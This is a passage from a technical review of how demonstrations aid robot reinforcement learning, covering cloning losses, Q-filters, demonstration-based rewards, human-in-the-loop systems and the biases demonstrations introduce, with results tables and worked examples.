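| 2 blocks, sparse | 99% | 97% | 65% | 0% | 65% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 99% | 89% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | 1% | 54% | – | – | – |
| 4 blocks, step | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 blocks, step | 49% | 50% | – | – | – |
| 6 blocks, step | 4% | 32% | – | – | – |

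Nair and colleagues ran only five random seeds per method for three blocks, two for four and five blocks, and one for six. Each figure is the median of the best success rate that each run reached, which somewhat overstates every method's performance. The gap between 99% and 1% on three blocks is far too large for these problems to matter, but the six-block figures, 32% against 4%, come from a single run of each method.

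### Why agents without the cloning loss stopped early

An agent with demonstrations only in its buffer learned to add one block to a four-block tower and then paused. Nair and colleagues attribute the pause to the risk that a clumsy attempt at the next block could knock down those already in place, even though the buffer contained evidence that taller towers earn more.

Raw progress rewards create this stopping-short problem. With k blocks in place, the agent earns k − 1 per step, and placing the next block raises this to k. Suppose an attempt fails with probability q, and a failure brings down everything but the first block and leaves no time to rebuild. Ignoring the time the move takes, trying is worthwhile only if (1 − q)k exceeds k − 1, or q < 1/k. An agent with two blocks in place should therefore try only if the risk is below 50%, and one with five in place only if it is below 20%.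 An agent that has not yet learned to place the third block fails much more than half the time, so it stops and never gets the practice that would reduce the risk.

The cloning loss breaks this deadlock because it pushes the policy towards the demonstrator's next move regardless of the current risk. The Q-filter could restore the deadlock, since it drops the cloning term wherever the critic gives pausing a higher value than continuing. This may be one reason the filter gave mixed results on the taller towers. Nair and colleagues suggest another reason, that the step reward makes the agent less dependent on demonstrations and so less affected by their flaws.

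### Starting episodes from demonstrated states

Demonstrations also contain states in which the task is nearly done. For some training episodes, the program placed the arm and blocks in a random state from a random demonstration, set that demonstration's final state as the goal, and let the agent act for the usual number of steps. Popov and colleagues had found that a similar method could replace all their shaping terms when stacking one brick on another.

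When episodes started from demonstrated states, the agent regularly encountered almost complete towers and the high rewards that a pausing agent never receives. Success rose from 1% to 54% on four blocks under the sparse reward, and from 4% to 32% on six blocks under the step reward. But these starts reduced final success from 99% to 89% with three blocks, and from 91% to 73% with four blocks under the step reward. With five blocks, the success rate in the table did not change, although Nair and colleagues say the starts helped there too.

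Starting some episodes from demonstration states, such as a partly built tower, has two proposed drawbacks. The agent practises late stages too much for a task that always starts with blocks scattered on the table, and the critic sees high rewards unusually often, so it overestimates returns. If the agent would not have got stuck without these starts, they bring only the drawbacks. With three blocks, learning was faster at first but levelled off lower. The method also requires a simulator that can be set to any state. On a physical robot, someone would have to rebuild a partial tower before each such episode.

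### A reward learned from the demonstrator

All the routes so far either copy actions or replay transitions. Ding and colleagues instead learned a reward for resembling the demonstrator. Their method, goalGAIL, extends an existing technique, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), to tasks with many goals:

1. A second network, the discriminator, receives a state, an action and a goal. It learns to output a number D near 1 for the demonstrator's transitions and near 0 for the agent's.
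2. The agent receives log D as a reward. This is 0 if the discriminator takes its action for the demonstrator's and about −2.3 if D is 0.1.
3. The program mixes this with the sparse reward for reaching the goal, giving weights of 0.1 and 0.9.
4. As the agent improves, the discriminator keeps training on its new behaviour.

"Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning", the paper that introduced goalGAIL, relabelled its demonstrations by treating later states in each recording as goals. A person who moves from A to C by way of B has also shown how to get from A to B. A 100-step recording therefore gives 5,050 pairs of an action and a possible goal, instead of 100 pairs with the original goal. The extra pairs are useful provided that the demonstrator took something close to the shortest route. Relabelling improved both behavioural cloning and goalGAIL on all four of the paper's simulated tasks.

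With 20 demonstrations and five seeds per method, goalGAIL learned much faster than relabelling alone in a four-room maze, a pushing task, Fetch pick-and-place and two-block stacking. GAIL without the goal reward learned quickly and then levelled off, because its reward gave the agent no incentive to reach goals far from those in the demonstrations. Relabelling alone eventually matched goalGAIL's success, so the learned reward sped up training without improving final performance. In Nair and colleagues' experiments, however, relabelling failed completely on pick-and-place, which again suggests that small differences in the task determine whether an agent learns to grasp.

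goalGAIL's discriminator can take the next state instead of the action, so demonstrations don't need recorded actions and a person could, for example, move the arm by hand. Even without actions, goalGAIL beat relabelling combined with a cloning loss on every task except pick-and-place. It also performed much better when the demonstrator often acted at random.

Log D is not potential-based, so it can in principle change which policy is best. Ding and colleagues planned to anneal its weight for this reason, but found annealing unnecessary in their four tasks.

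### A potential built from one or two recordings

Demonstrations can also supply a dense reward that keeps the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (Koprulu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a state's potential as the sum of two estimates. One is higher the fewer steps the agent is from a point on a recorded path, and the other is higher the closer that point is to the goal. The method uses the point with the highest total. With a discount of 0.99, a state five steps from a point 40 steps before the end of the path scores about 0.96 + 0.67.

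The estimate of how many steps separate two states comes from earlier, general practice. In the experiments, a simulated arm first learned to push a puck up to 10 cm in any direction. It then had to push the puck into a U-shaped slot, using recordings that showed only the puck's positions. A hand-written controller, not a person, produced one recording from each starting area.

Goal states have a potential of 1, although Grześ's condition requires 0 where an episode ends. This does no harm here because every success ends with the same potential, which multiplies the return from any success by 1 + γ and keeps policies in the same order. A nonzero potential when an episode ends at a time limit can still distort the result.

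| Method | One starting area | Two starting areas |
|---|---|---|
| Potential only | 88% | 95% |
| Potential, recordings in the buffer, rising discount | 99% | 76% |
| Recordings in the buffer only | 30% | 47% |
| GAIL | 40% | 24% |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 51% | 22% |

The figures are average success rates over ten runs. Where the average was 76%, the median was 96%, so probably two of the ten runs failed almost completely while the rest did well. The trained agents finished in about 30 steps, compared with about 100 in the demonstrations, which is consistent with the potential guiding the agents without tying them to the demonstrated speed.

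The "rising discount" in the second row is meant to make the agent follow the potential more closely at first. Training begins with a discount of 0, so the agent prefers whatever raises the potential immediately, and the discount then rises to its normal value. The invariance theorem requires the learner and the shaping reward to use the same discount, so its guarantee holds only at the end of the schedule.

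### Goals taken from demonstrations

Relabelling usually takes its substitute goals from the agent's own attempts. On a long task, the agent may become good at reaching states near its starting point but never finish. In *Wish You Were Here*, Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues (2021) took the substitute goals from demonstrated states instead, so the agent practised reaching points on the way to a solution. A transition earned a reward if it ended close enough to one of these points. Closeness was measured in a compact description of the state designed to reflect progress.

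In the hardest task, two simulated arms had to pick up an audio plug and its socket, align them and insert the plug into the socket. The table gives average success over 12 seeds. Every method except cloning used the demonstrations both in the replay buffer and in an annealed cloning loss.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | No relabelling | Goals from the agent's own attempts | Goals from demonstrations |
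|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 16% | 4% | 18% | 79% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| 5 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

Results varied greatly between runs when there were few demonstrations. With only one, the standard deviation was 18 percentage points, which was larger than the average. On an easier task, where the arms only had to bring two cable ends together, the method without relabelling succeeded in almost every attempt, and the new goals did not improve on this. Here too, the gain was largest where the agent could not find the decisive movement on its own.

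### Real robots with a person at hand

The six hours that Nair and colleagues estimated for pick-and-place on a physical robot now look slow for a single fixed skill. *SERL* (2024) presents a software library that trained real-robot policies for inserting a circuit board, routing a cable and moving an object in 25 to 50 minutes each on average. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, added live corrections to it. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

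1. A person records 20 to 30 demonstrations. These fill a separate buffer, which supplies half of every training batch.
2. The researchers train a classifier to judge from images whether the task is complete. The reward is sparse, positive on completion and zero otherwise.
3. While the robot practises, the person watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a small hand controller, when it goes wrong. The corrections become training data.

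Luo and colleagues used no shaping reward because they found such rewards time-consuming to design and sometimes infeasible. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots reached near-perfect success on almost all the tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer, fitting a timing belt with two arms and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long per attempt. The improvement therefore came from practice rather than extra human data, though a person had to stay at the robot throughout training to provide corrections.

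Operators also have to learn when not to intervene. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions significantly affected learning, and proposes a protocol. The operator completes the first three to five episodes in full, then lets the robot explore until the episode times out. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again. The paper acknowledges that people cannot follow this protocol strictly.

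More recent systems automate some of the interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL on five real tasks and raised the average success rate by 8.6%. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reached a success rate of 89.67% on five tasks after 29 to 131 minutes of training each, but on some of them the automatic help produced no new successes, so a person still had to step in. Training still usually starts from demonstrations. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) begins each of its five real tasks with 20 successful demonstrations before a person adds corrections.

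### Training from a single demonstration

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the operator with AutoSERL, a program that uses one recorded path as a guide rail.

The program compares the gripper's position with a short stretch of the path, which moves forward as the episode proceeds. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point of that stretch, and that point is not behind the gripper, the program drives the arm back to within 5 mm. If the arm stops making progress near the object for 20 steps, the program returns it to a safe point and replays the recorded movement up to the moment of contact. When an episode succeeds with fewer than ten interventions, the program switches off for the rest of training.

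The table shows how many minutes of training each method took to succeed in all 50 test attempts. It also shows how the older system, *SERL*, performed with 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL, and how cloning performed.

| Task | AutoSERL, 1 demonstration | HIL-SERL, 20 demonstrations plus corrections | *SERL*, same time as AutoSERL | Cloning (demonstrations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
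| USB insertion | 8 min | 6 min | 20/50 | 5/50 (20) |
| Plug insertion | 8 min | 8 min | 0/50 | 2/50 (20) |
| Hanging a hanger | 33 min | 48 min | 0/50 | 37/50 (10) |
| Hanging a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min | 6/50 | 38/50 (10) |
| Hanging a spoon | 35 min | 70 min | 0/50 | 0/50 (10) |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min | 0/50 | 35/50 (1) |

AutoSERL's result against HIL-SERL is impressive, since it needed 154 minutes in total against 237 and no operator to take over. The comparison with the older system is less fair, because that system was stopped at the point when AutoSERL had finished, after only eight minutes for the insertion tasks, and might have succeeded with more time. These tests also used the same objects and starting positions every time. In the insertion tasks, the gripper started about 15 cm from its target and worked within a space about 6 cm wide. Liu and colleagues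 varied the starting position by up to 3 cm in each direction for plug insertion, and AutoSERL still learned better than the older system. With the starting position fixed, all five seeds reached 100% success or close to it.

The single recording produces many more guided examples here than it would if it were only stored in a buffer, because each time the program drives the arm back, the resulting transitions enter the demonstration buffer. When Liu and colleagues removed the recovery step but kept the guide rail, the agent did worse than with neither, probably because the rail kept steering the arm into places where it got stuck.

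In plug insertion, the agent also outperformed the recording that guided it, taking 54 steps instead of 99. This depended on the interventions ending in time. In the drawer task, an agent whose interventions never ended peaked after about 19,500 training steps and then got worse.

Although the method uses only one recording, a person still had to mark which attempts had succeeded, choose the two recovery points by replaying the path on the robot, and record a path that avoided obstacles. The method suits tasks that can go wrong in only a few ways, since one path cannot show how to recover from many kinds of failure.

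### What the recordings cost, and when they saved nothing

Researchers rarely report how long it takes to record good demonstrations, but Sun, Van and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility*. An operator who had occasionally used virtual reality guided a simulated arm around an obstacle to a cube. The program accepted an attempt only if the arm reached the cube within five seconds without touching anything. The operator made 230 attempts in 35 minutes, and the program accepted ten. Those ten recordings contain 433 transitions, or about 43 seconds of movement. Nair and colleagues likewise rejected more than half of their tower recordings, because the person had knocked the tower down while letting go of a block.

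The ten recordings helped little. The agent had already practised for about a million steps with a smaller obstacle, and it was rewarded for each bit of progress towards the cube. After the obstacle grew, plain reinforcement learning recovered in five runs out of six within 150,000 further steps. Agents that used the operator's recordings and a cloning loss on the actor recovered in at most one run out of six, with or without the Q-filter. Even flawless recordings, produced by a trained policy, did not reliably speed up recovery under any method.

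Sun and colleagues got six out of six recoveries with a different method. A separate policy clones the demonstrator, and the critic estimates the value of the next state under both this policy and the main one. The training target weights the higher estimate at 80% and the lower at 20%. The recordings influence the main policy only through the critic, so they cannot pull its actions directly towards the demonstrator's.

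Demonstrations mattered more when the new layout was harder to solve by exploration. With a pillar in the arm's usual path and ten demonstrations recorded from a scripted controller, the two-policy method succeeded in 83% of test attempts, the cloning loss in 50% and plain reinforcement learning in none. With a tall box as the obstacle, the cloning loss succeeded in every attempt and the other two methods in 17%. No method was best in all of these scenes, although the robot, the pre-trained agent and the amount of training were the same.

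In the original scene, recording the ten demonstrations took the operator 35 minutes and prevented at most one failed run in six. Each retraining run took about two hours, unattended, on a shared graphics card.

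## How demonstrations bias the learned behaviour

Demonstrations can change the behaviour an agent ends up with even when the reward depends only on success. The simplest case is a cloning loss that stays in the policy update throughout training, where it acts as a penalty for differing from the demonstrator.

### The pull of a permanent penalty

Suppose an arm has to choose how hard to push a block, and call this choice a. The best push is a*, and the value of any push is −(a − a*)². The demonstrator pushed with a_d. If the cloning loss has weight λ, training maximises

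−(a − a*)² − λ(a − a_d)²

The derivative is zero when (a − a*) + λ(a − a_d) = 0, so the learner settles at

a = (a* + λa_d)/(1 + λ)

The learned push is a weighted average of the best push, a*, and the demonstrated one, a_d. With a* = 1, a_d = 0.6 and a cloning weight of λ = 1, the learner settles at 0.8. It loses 0.04 of value, compared with the demonstrator's 0.16, but more training will not bring it any closer to 1. A smaller weight reduces the error, giving a push of about 0.96 for λ = 0.1, but only a weight of zero removes it. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their own cloning loss, on its own, leaves the policy "always tied back to the demonstrations".

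The error also depends on how steeply the value falls away from the best push. If the value is −k(a − a*)², the learner settles at (ka* + λa_d)/(k + λ), where a* is the best push, a_d is the demonstrator's push and λ is the weight on imitation. With a* = 1, a_d = 0.6 and λ = 1, the learner settles at 0.96 when k = 10 and at 0.64 when k = 0.1. It loses only about 0.013 of value in both cases, because it strays far from the best push only where the value falls slowly. But if k = 0, every push earns the same task reward, and the learner copies the demonstrator exactly for any λ > 0.

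The formula assumes that the value has a single peak. If the demonstrator moved the arm to the left of an obstacle and the agent has found a quicker route to the right, a compromise between the two routes hits the obstacle.

### When the Q-filter removes the pull

If the critic is exact, the Q-filter removes this pull toward the demonstrations by dropping the cloning term wherever the critic assigns a higher value to the policy's action than to the demonstrated one. In the pushing example, the term disappears once the policy's push passes 0.6, and the push then increases to 1.

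If an inaccurate critic underrates the push of 1 by more than 0.16 relative to the demonstrated push, the cloning term stays on and pulls the policy back toward the demonstration. If the critic overrates an untrained policy's poor pushes, the filter removes the demonstrator's guidance when the agent needs it. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) adds its filter to the cloning loss only after obtaining a reliable estimate of how much better one action is than another.

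A filter based on an accurate critic can still reject useful demonstrated actions, because the critic estimates the return from taking the demonstrated action once and then following the agent's own policy. For example, closing the fingers around a block has little estimated value if the agent cannot yet lift it, so the filter may discard the first step of a sequence that would have worked. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance* (2019) describes a related difficulty in comparing the agent with a guiding controller. A difference in value between two controllers does not show which of their later actions caused it, so copying only the first action may be a mistake.

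In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) compared the filter with a cloning weight that falls steadily to zero. They used three simulated running robots and 100 recordings per robot from a half-trained controller. They trained a policy to copy the recordings, then pulled the agent towards that policy's actions. The table shows total reward.

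| Robot | Average recording | Falling weight | Q-filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,636 | 4,704 | 1,810 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,946 | 7,602 | 1,631 |
| Walker2d | 2,872 | 4,065 | 3,156 |

On two of the three robots, the filtered agent performed worse than the average recording. Liu and colleagues suggest that the critic's early errors weakened the guidance, or that the filter switches too abruptly between copying and not copying. They did not test these explanations separately. Their filter also evaluated the copy's actions in the states the agent visited, including some the recordings may not have covered, whereas Nair's evaluates recorded actions in recorded states.

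After a fraction x of training, their schedule gives weight x to the value and 1 − x to copying. In the pushing example, the preferred push therefore moves from 0.6 at the start to 0.8 halfway and 1 at the end. *SCAPE* (2021) argues that nobody knows in advance how fast to lower the copying weight, and that lowering it does not stop the agent from copying undesirable behaviour in flawed recordings. It therefore also uses a Q-filter.

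### A neighbourhood of human actions

*ReF-HIL* uses human actions to limit where the policy may search, without penalising it for differing from them inside those limits. It works as follows:

1. A reference policy, trained on successful human experience, proposes an action a_ref in each state.
2. A network learns a score for every action, which is high close to the actions that people took in similar states.
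3. The permitted neighbourhood contains every action that scores at least 90% as high as a_ref.
4. Inside the neighbourhood, the policy simply follows the critic. Outside it, the program replaces the critic's estimate with the value of a_ref, minus a fixed cost and minus the squared distance from a_ref.

An action outside the neighbourhood can therefore never look better than the reference action, which protects the policy from actions that the critic overrates for lack of data. In the pushing example with a reference push of 0.6, a neighbourhood that extends 0.5 in each direction lets the policy reach exactly 1. If it extends only 0.2, the policy stops at 0.8, as it did under the penalty. The score is a sum of bell curves of width σ around human actions. If people always took the same action in a state, the neighbourhood extends only about 0.46σ from that action, but it is usually wider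 if their actions varied.

*ReF-HIL* tested the effect of applying a penalty for leaving a_ref inside the neighbourhood too, on a task in which a robot routes two branches of a cable into slots. After about 70 minutes, the agent without the penalty succeeded in 90% of recent attempts and needed no human help. The agent with the penalty succeeded in 45%, and a person still controlled it 11.3% of the time.

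This supports the calculation, but the evidence is one training run per variant, with 18 successes against 9 in 20 recent attempts each. The reference policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts in a separate run. The calculation does not explain why the penalised agent did no better than its reference, because in the pushing example a compromise is always better than the action it is pulled towards. The cause could be chance, or a value function with several peaks, since a movement halfway between two workable ways of handling a cable may not work.

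### Exploration confined to where people went

Demonstrations in the buffer, a cloning loss and starts from demonstrated states all steer the agent towards states that people visited, so it gathers little evidence about better routes elsewhere. The critic then has little basis for giving those routes a higher value, even if the reward would favour them.

*ReF-HIL* shows this cost directly, because its neighbourhood can be switched off. In a task where the robot fits a gear onto a shaft hole and meshes it with another gear, switching it off raised success from 95% to 100% and cut the average attempt from 40 steps to 20. Failed attempts, which count as the full 150 steps, explain only part of that drop, since successful attempts with the neighbourhood averaged about 34 steps. The paper suggests that a task needing only small adjustments gains little from human guidance, and that inconsistent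 corrections make the restriction worse.

Confining the agent to the neighbourhood raised success on the other four tasks, by as much as 18 percentage points on cable routing. Confinement hurts performance when the agent could have found a better method alone, but it helps when the agent would otherwise have wasted its limited time on hopeless actions.

### Errors that build up outside the recorded states

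On long tasks such as block stacking, a cloned policy's small errors carry it away from the recorded states. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps. If it always recovers at once, it gets about 2 steps wrong in an episode of 200. If it never recovers, it gets about 114 wrong on average, compared with about 11 in an episode of 50. Without recovery, the number of wrong steps therefore grows much faster than the length of the task.

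A measurement in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Mattson and Brown, 2026) fits this mechanism. In the paper's Buzzwire task, two simulated agents attached to a ball must move it through a narrow corridor without touching the walls. Episodes last 200 steps, with a reward of −1 per step until the ball arrives, so a return of −70 means that the ball took roughly 70 steps. A scripted controller scored −71.2, and policies cloned from it scored −137.5.

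The gap can't be attributed to accumulating errors alone, because the cloned policies learned from only 12 recorded episodes, and a lack of data could also have hurt them on familiar states. The recording method also reduces the accumulation of errors. The demonstrator controls one agent at a time while the other follows its current cloned policy, so the recordings include situations that the partly trained team gets into.

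Practice corrects such errors, because the agent experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues keep the cloned policies in use during this practice. At each step, every agent has one action proposed by its cloned policy and one by its learning policy, and the critics choose among the four combinations. Each learning policy also receives a penalty for differing from its clone, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1:

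gate = σ((Q(clone) − Q(policy))/β)

Here σ is the sigmoid function and β sets how sharply the gate opens. The gate is a soft version of the Q-filter, close to 1 where the critics assign a higher value to the clone's action and close to 0 where they assign a higher value to the policy's own, though it never reaches 0.

With this method, the learned policies reached −68.9, slightly better than the scripted controller. Without the gated penalty, they averaged only −111.6 and varied widely between runs. An imitation penalty can therefore improve the final behaviour if, unlike the one in the cable-routing test, it is gated to fade wherever the agent has found something better.

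### Scripted and human demonstrations compared

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the Buzzwire experiment with human demonstrations from one of the authors, who steered the agents with a gamepad. The table gives the average final return over five runs, with the standard error where it matters for the comparison.

| Method | Scripted demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policies only | −137.5 | −143.4 |
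| Demonstrations in a separate replay buffer | −85.9 ± 8.1 | −132.9 ± 26.6 |
| Cloning loss with a falling weight | −111.2 ± 4.9 | −109.4 ± 6.8 |
| Cloned policies kept in use, with the gated penalty | −68.9 ± 0.7 | −87.7 ± 3.2 |

The performance of the replay-buffer agents dropped the most, almost to the level of the cloned policies. Zhang and colleagues argue that these agents keep replaying inconsistent movements, while their own method follows the demonstrator only where the critics still assign a higher value to the clone's action.

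The size of the replay-buffer agents' 47-point fall is uncertain because it is less than twice its standard error. The evidence is firmer that human demonstrations lowered the result of even the best method, the gated one, whose 19-point fall is almost six times its standard error. The gated method still overtook the cloned policies nearly as quickly, after about 123,000 steps with human demonstrations and 117,000 with scripted ones. The agents with a cloning loss did equally badly with either kind.

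The experiment cannot show how much of this comes from the demonstrator being human. The human set had 24 episodes, twice as many as the scripted set, but only 13 reached the goal. A more skilled person might have done less damage, just as a clumsy script might have done the same amount.

Human recordings gave mixed results for Liu and colleagues too. In a task where a simulated hand hammers in a nail, over half of their 100 virtual-reality recordings failed to drive the nail. One method that stored the recordings in its buffer scored 205, while an agent without demonstrations scored 2,628, though the two used different learning algorithms. Another buffer-based method scored 5,283 with the same recordings. Their own method, which lowers the weight on cloning as training proceeds, scored 9,327.

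### Copying what merely accompanies the right action

A recording contains everything the person did, including detours, pauses and habits that don't contribute to success, and cloning fits all of it equally. The k = 0 case in the pushing example shows that even a tiny imitation penalty preserves a habit exactly if the task reward doesn't depend on it.

Demonstrations can also bias which features the policy relies on. If the block was always on the left of the table when the demonstrator closed the gripper, a network may learn to close the gripper whenever the arm is on the left. This rule reproduces the recordings perfectly but fails when the block is elsewhere. Practice exposes the mistake only if the training episodes include blocks in other positions.

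*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) gives an example of an agent copying a habit from its demonstration. The agent had to cross an empty 20-by-20 grid between opposite corners. Any route that only moves right or up is equally short, and there are about 35 billion of them. The single demonstration ran along the bottom edge and then up the right edge, and the trained agent spent most of its time on those cells.

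A habit of following the edge is harmless in an empty grid, but it could matter a great deal on a real table, and the success rate would not reveal it. The experiment does not test whether a network relies on the wrong inputs, because the agent's only information about its surroundings was its position.

### Turning a flawed demonstration into a series of goals

The *D-Shape* agent kept to the demonstrated route although the method has no cloning loss and comes with a proof that it preserves the best policies. The method needs one recording, which may be flawed and need not include actions:

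1. At each step, the agent receives its own state and, as its current goal, the state that the demonstrator reached next. The goal therefore moves along the recording as the episode proceeds.
2. The training reward is the task reward plus potential-based shaping, with the potential equal to minus the distance to the current goal.
3. After the episode, the program relabels each transition with three pairs of consecutive states that the agent itself reached. It recomputes the shaping reward for each pair and leaves the task reward unchanged.
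4. The agent learns from the original and relabelled transitions by Q-learning.
5. At test time, the agent again receives the demonstrated states as goals.

The experiments used no discounting. An agent on the demonstrated path is one cell from its current goal and, after a correct step, one cell from the next, so its shaping reward is −1 + 1 = 0. If it steps backwards, the next goal is three cells away, and it receives −3 + 1 = −2. It regains these 2 points by the end of the episode at the latest, because the final state has a potential of 0. The total shaping reward is therefore 1 in every episode, whichever route the agent takes. By contrast, the agent can permanently reduce an imitation penalty by staying close to the demonstrator.

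Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy in this setting is also a best policy for the task reward, whatever states the demonstration contains. The demonstrated goals affect neither the task reward nor how the agent moves, so telling the agent about them does not change which actions are best. By the invariance theorem, the shaping does not change which actions are best either. At test time the agent can follow any sequence of goals it could have encountered in training.

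The *D-Shape* experiments used grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 cells, a reward of −1 per step and 30 runs per setting. With a good demonstration, *D-Shape* learned faster than plain Q-learning and three other methods that used the demonstration. When the demonstrations ended in the wrong place, up to 6 cells from the goal on the two smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest, the agent still learned to reach the real goal by a shortest route.

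*D-Shape* compares its method with adding the negative distance to the next demonstrated state directly to the reward. With a weight of 1, the agent also reached the best return, but more slowly. With a weight of 25, its return moved away from the best one. Removing parts of the method showed that most of the gain in speed came from the shaping and the rest from relabelling. Showing the agent the demonstrated states without either did not help.

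### How far the guarantee reaches

The invariance theorem does not depend on grids, and a potential that Koprulu and colleagues built from recordings worked for a simulated arm pushing a puck. But the *D-Shape* proof also assumes that the set of goals is discrete and that each goal depends only on the previous state, goal and action. Wang and colleagues say their program meets the second condition only approximately, because relabelling takes goals from elsewhere in the same episode.

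The grids also suit the method unusually well because they have no obstacles, so the distance between two cells is the number of steps between them. As with any distance-based potential, this breaks down when a robot arm has to take a detour, and the distance between camera images may mean very little. Wang and colleagues expect that continuous tasks may need learned representations of the goals, and they note that *D-Shape* brings no benefit if its potential does not help the learner.

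Each of their experiments also had one fixed target. An agent that must place a block at any given target would need that target as a separate input, alongside the demonstrated states. The proof should still apply to each target separately, but a demonstration that leads to one target could be a poor guide to another. As with any potential-based shaping, the guarantee is only that the best policy stays the same, so training may still end with a different policy.

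### When the policy leaves the demonstrations behind

Demonstrations can also constrain a policy too little. In *ExoStart*, Si, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded an operator who wore a glove-like frame with the same joints as a three-fingered robot hand. The operator gave 9 to 15 demonstrations of each of seven tasks, such as turning a key in a lock. A planning program converted these into trajectories that obey the simulator's physics. Training started some episodes from states along those trajectories and rewarded only success, so no term in the objective pulled the policy towards the operator's movements.

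The policies succeeded in 89% to 99% of simulated attempts, but some used shortcuts or moved the joints unrealistically fast. Si and colleagues responded by adding rules that end an episode early. For example, when the hand has to pick up an earphone case and open it in the air, the episode ends if the lid opens while the case is touching the basket floor. In five of the seven tasks, the episode also ends if the palm tilts too far from facing down.

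Even with these rules, the policy sometimes departed from the demonstration. The operator unscrewed a nut with three fingers, but the policy learned to use two. The success test for this task requires only that the nut end up on its side on a holder with no finger gripping it. On the real robot, a camera-based copy of this policy succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts, but Si and colleagues do not report whether three fingers would have done better.

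In a task where the hand installs a light bulb, the policy exploited a simulator flaw that let the bulb pass through the thin walls of its socket. The policy succeeded in 98% of simulated attempts, but its camera-based copy succeeded in only 1 of 50 attempts on the real robot. The operator had installed a physical bulb, so the original recordings did not show this behaviour, but they were used only for starting states.

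Even as starting states, the demonstrations influenced the final policy's behaviour. When Si and colleagues retrained the key task from a single demonstration, success in simulation stayed at 99%, but success on the real robot fell from 28 of 50 attempts to 17, and the hand dropped the key more often during insertion. They suggest that one recording gave the policy too little variety.

Si and colleagues describe a trade-off in how closely the policy should follow demonstrations. Forcing it to match the operator could make it learn worse behaviour and would require more complicated rewards and termination rules, while leaving it free typically produces unwanted behaviour. Their termination rules are a compromise, but like Osei's penalty, they cover only the shortcuts that the designer already knows about.

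## What success tests, shaping rewards and demonstrations leave unspecified

A shaping reward can teach an agent to circle a checkpoint, and a cloning loss can keep it imitating a clumsy demonstrator, so a designer might reasonably use neither. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead recommend a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which ends the episode. A designer can write such a reward without knowing how to do the task, and they argue that it does not bias the final solution. Many recent robot-learning systems also rely on outcome rewards alone, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026).

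The argument against adding guidance assumes that a bare success test specifies only the outcome, that the designer cares only about the outcome, and that guidance can only bias the result. All three premises need qualifying, but the second matters most because the argument depends on it.

### A success test also rewards speed

Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to move its fingertip to a target, using the same learning algorithm with three different rewards.

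| Reward | Per step outside the target | Per step inside the target | End of episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding | Minus the distance to the target | 1 | After 1,000 steps |
| Contact | 0 | 1 | After 1,000 steps |
| Minimum-time | −1 | −1 while still moving | When the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest |

The arm learned fastest with the guiding reward. Learning was slowest and varied most between runs with the minimum-time reward, but the final minimum-time policies were the best. They reached the target about three times faster on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one, and they stayed inside the target longer. On the hard version, they also earned more guiding reward than the agents trained on that reward.

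This supports the claim that guidance can harm the final behaviour, but guidance cannot be the whole explanation, because the contact reward contains no guidance either and its policies also fell short. For an arm that reaches the target and stays there, the contact reward equals the minimum-time reward plus 1 at every step. Apart from the effects of the time limit and the speed condition, the two rewards rank such arms in the same order, so most of the gap between their policies probably came from how training went.

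The minimum-time reward also specifies more than arrival time. The fingertip has to arrive almost at rest, and the agents trained on the other two rewards struggled to meet this condition. Vasan and colleagues also subtract a penalty whenever the arm runs out of time, because resetting a real robot takes time.

Even without such additions, a cost per step favours faster movements. With γ = 0.98, an arm that slams a block into place in 10 steps has a return of −9.1, and one that sets it down gently in 15 steps has a return of −13.1. The success test does not measure force, so the more forceful arm gets the higher return whenever force saves time.

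### What the block's final position leaves out

The Fetch tasks check only the block's position. An arm passes even if it scratches the table by dragging the block, cracks the block by squeezing it, or sweeps a glass onto the floor. Nothing can break in the simulated benchmark, so the block's position may be all the designer cares about, but in a kitchen the damage matters too. ExoStart had to add rules against shortcuts that passed its success tests.

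A designer can keep the reward sparse and still account for damage by writing a better success test. For example, the test could require that the block is at the target, the grip never exceeded 10 newtons, and nothing else moved. This works well when the designer can foresee the damage and the robot has sensors that detect it. But the force limit applies to the whole attempt, so the program has to add the highest force so far to the state, and hindsight relabelling has to check the limit too.

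Each condition added to the success test also makes success rarer. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained policy reaches the goal is a good early sign of whether learning will succeed. On real robots, they aimed for more than 10 successes in 20,000 steps. If only one in ten of an untrained arm's successes is gentle, requiring gentleness reduces 10 successes to one.

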